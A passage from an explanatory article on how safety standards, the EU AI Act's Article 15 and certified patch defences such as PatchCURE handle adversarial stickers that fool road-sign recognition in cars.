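The main technical standards leave a similar gap. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough, for example when a camera can't read a dirty sign. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so dirt and a sticker designed to imitate dirt fall under different standards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles.

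Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses the problem more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, and mentions inputs designed to make a model err. It calls for suitable technical measures but doesn't require proof of robustness. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to vehicles that need type approval, the official authorisation to sell a vehicle model. Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when writing future vehicle rules on AI.

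A manufacturer could still choose to certify its system. PatchCURE has a co-author at Qualcomm, which supplies chips to carmakers, but it was tested on research models and public images. Saxena and colleagues also used research models to compute their certificates for road signs. Outsiders can't run the same check on a commercial car, because they would need the network's outputs for hundreds of masked copies of each sign, and the dashboard shows only the final result.
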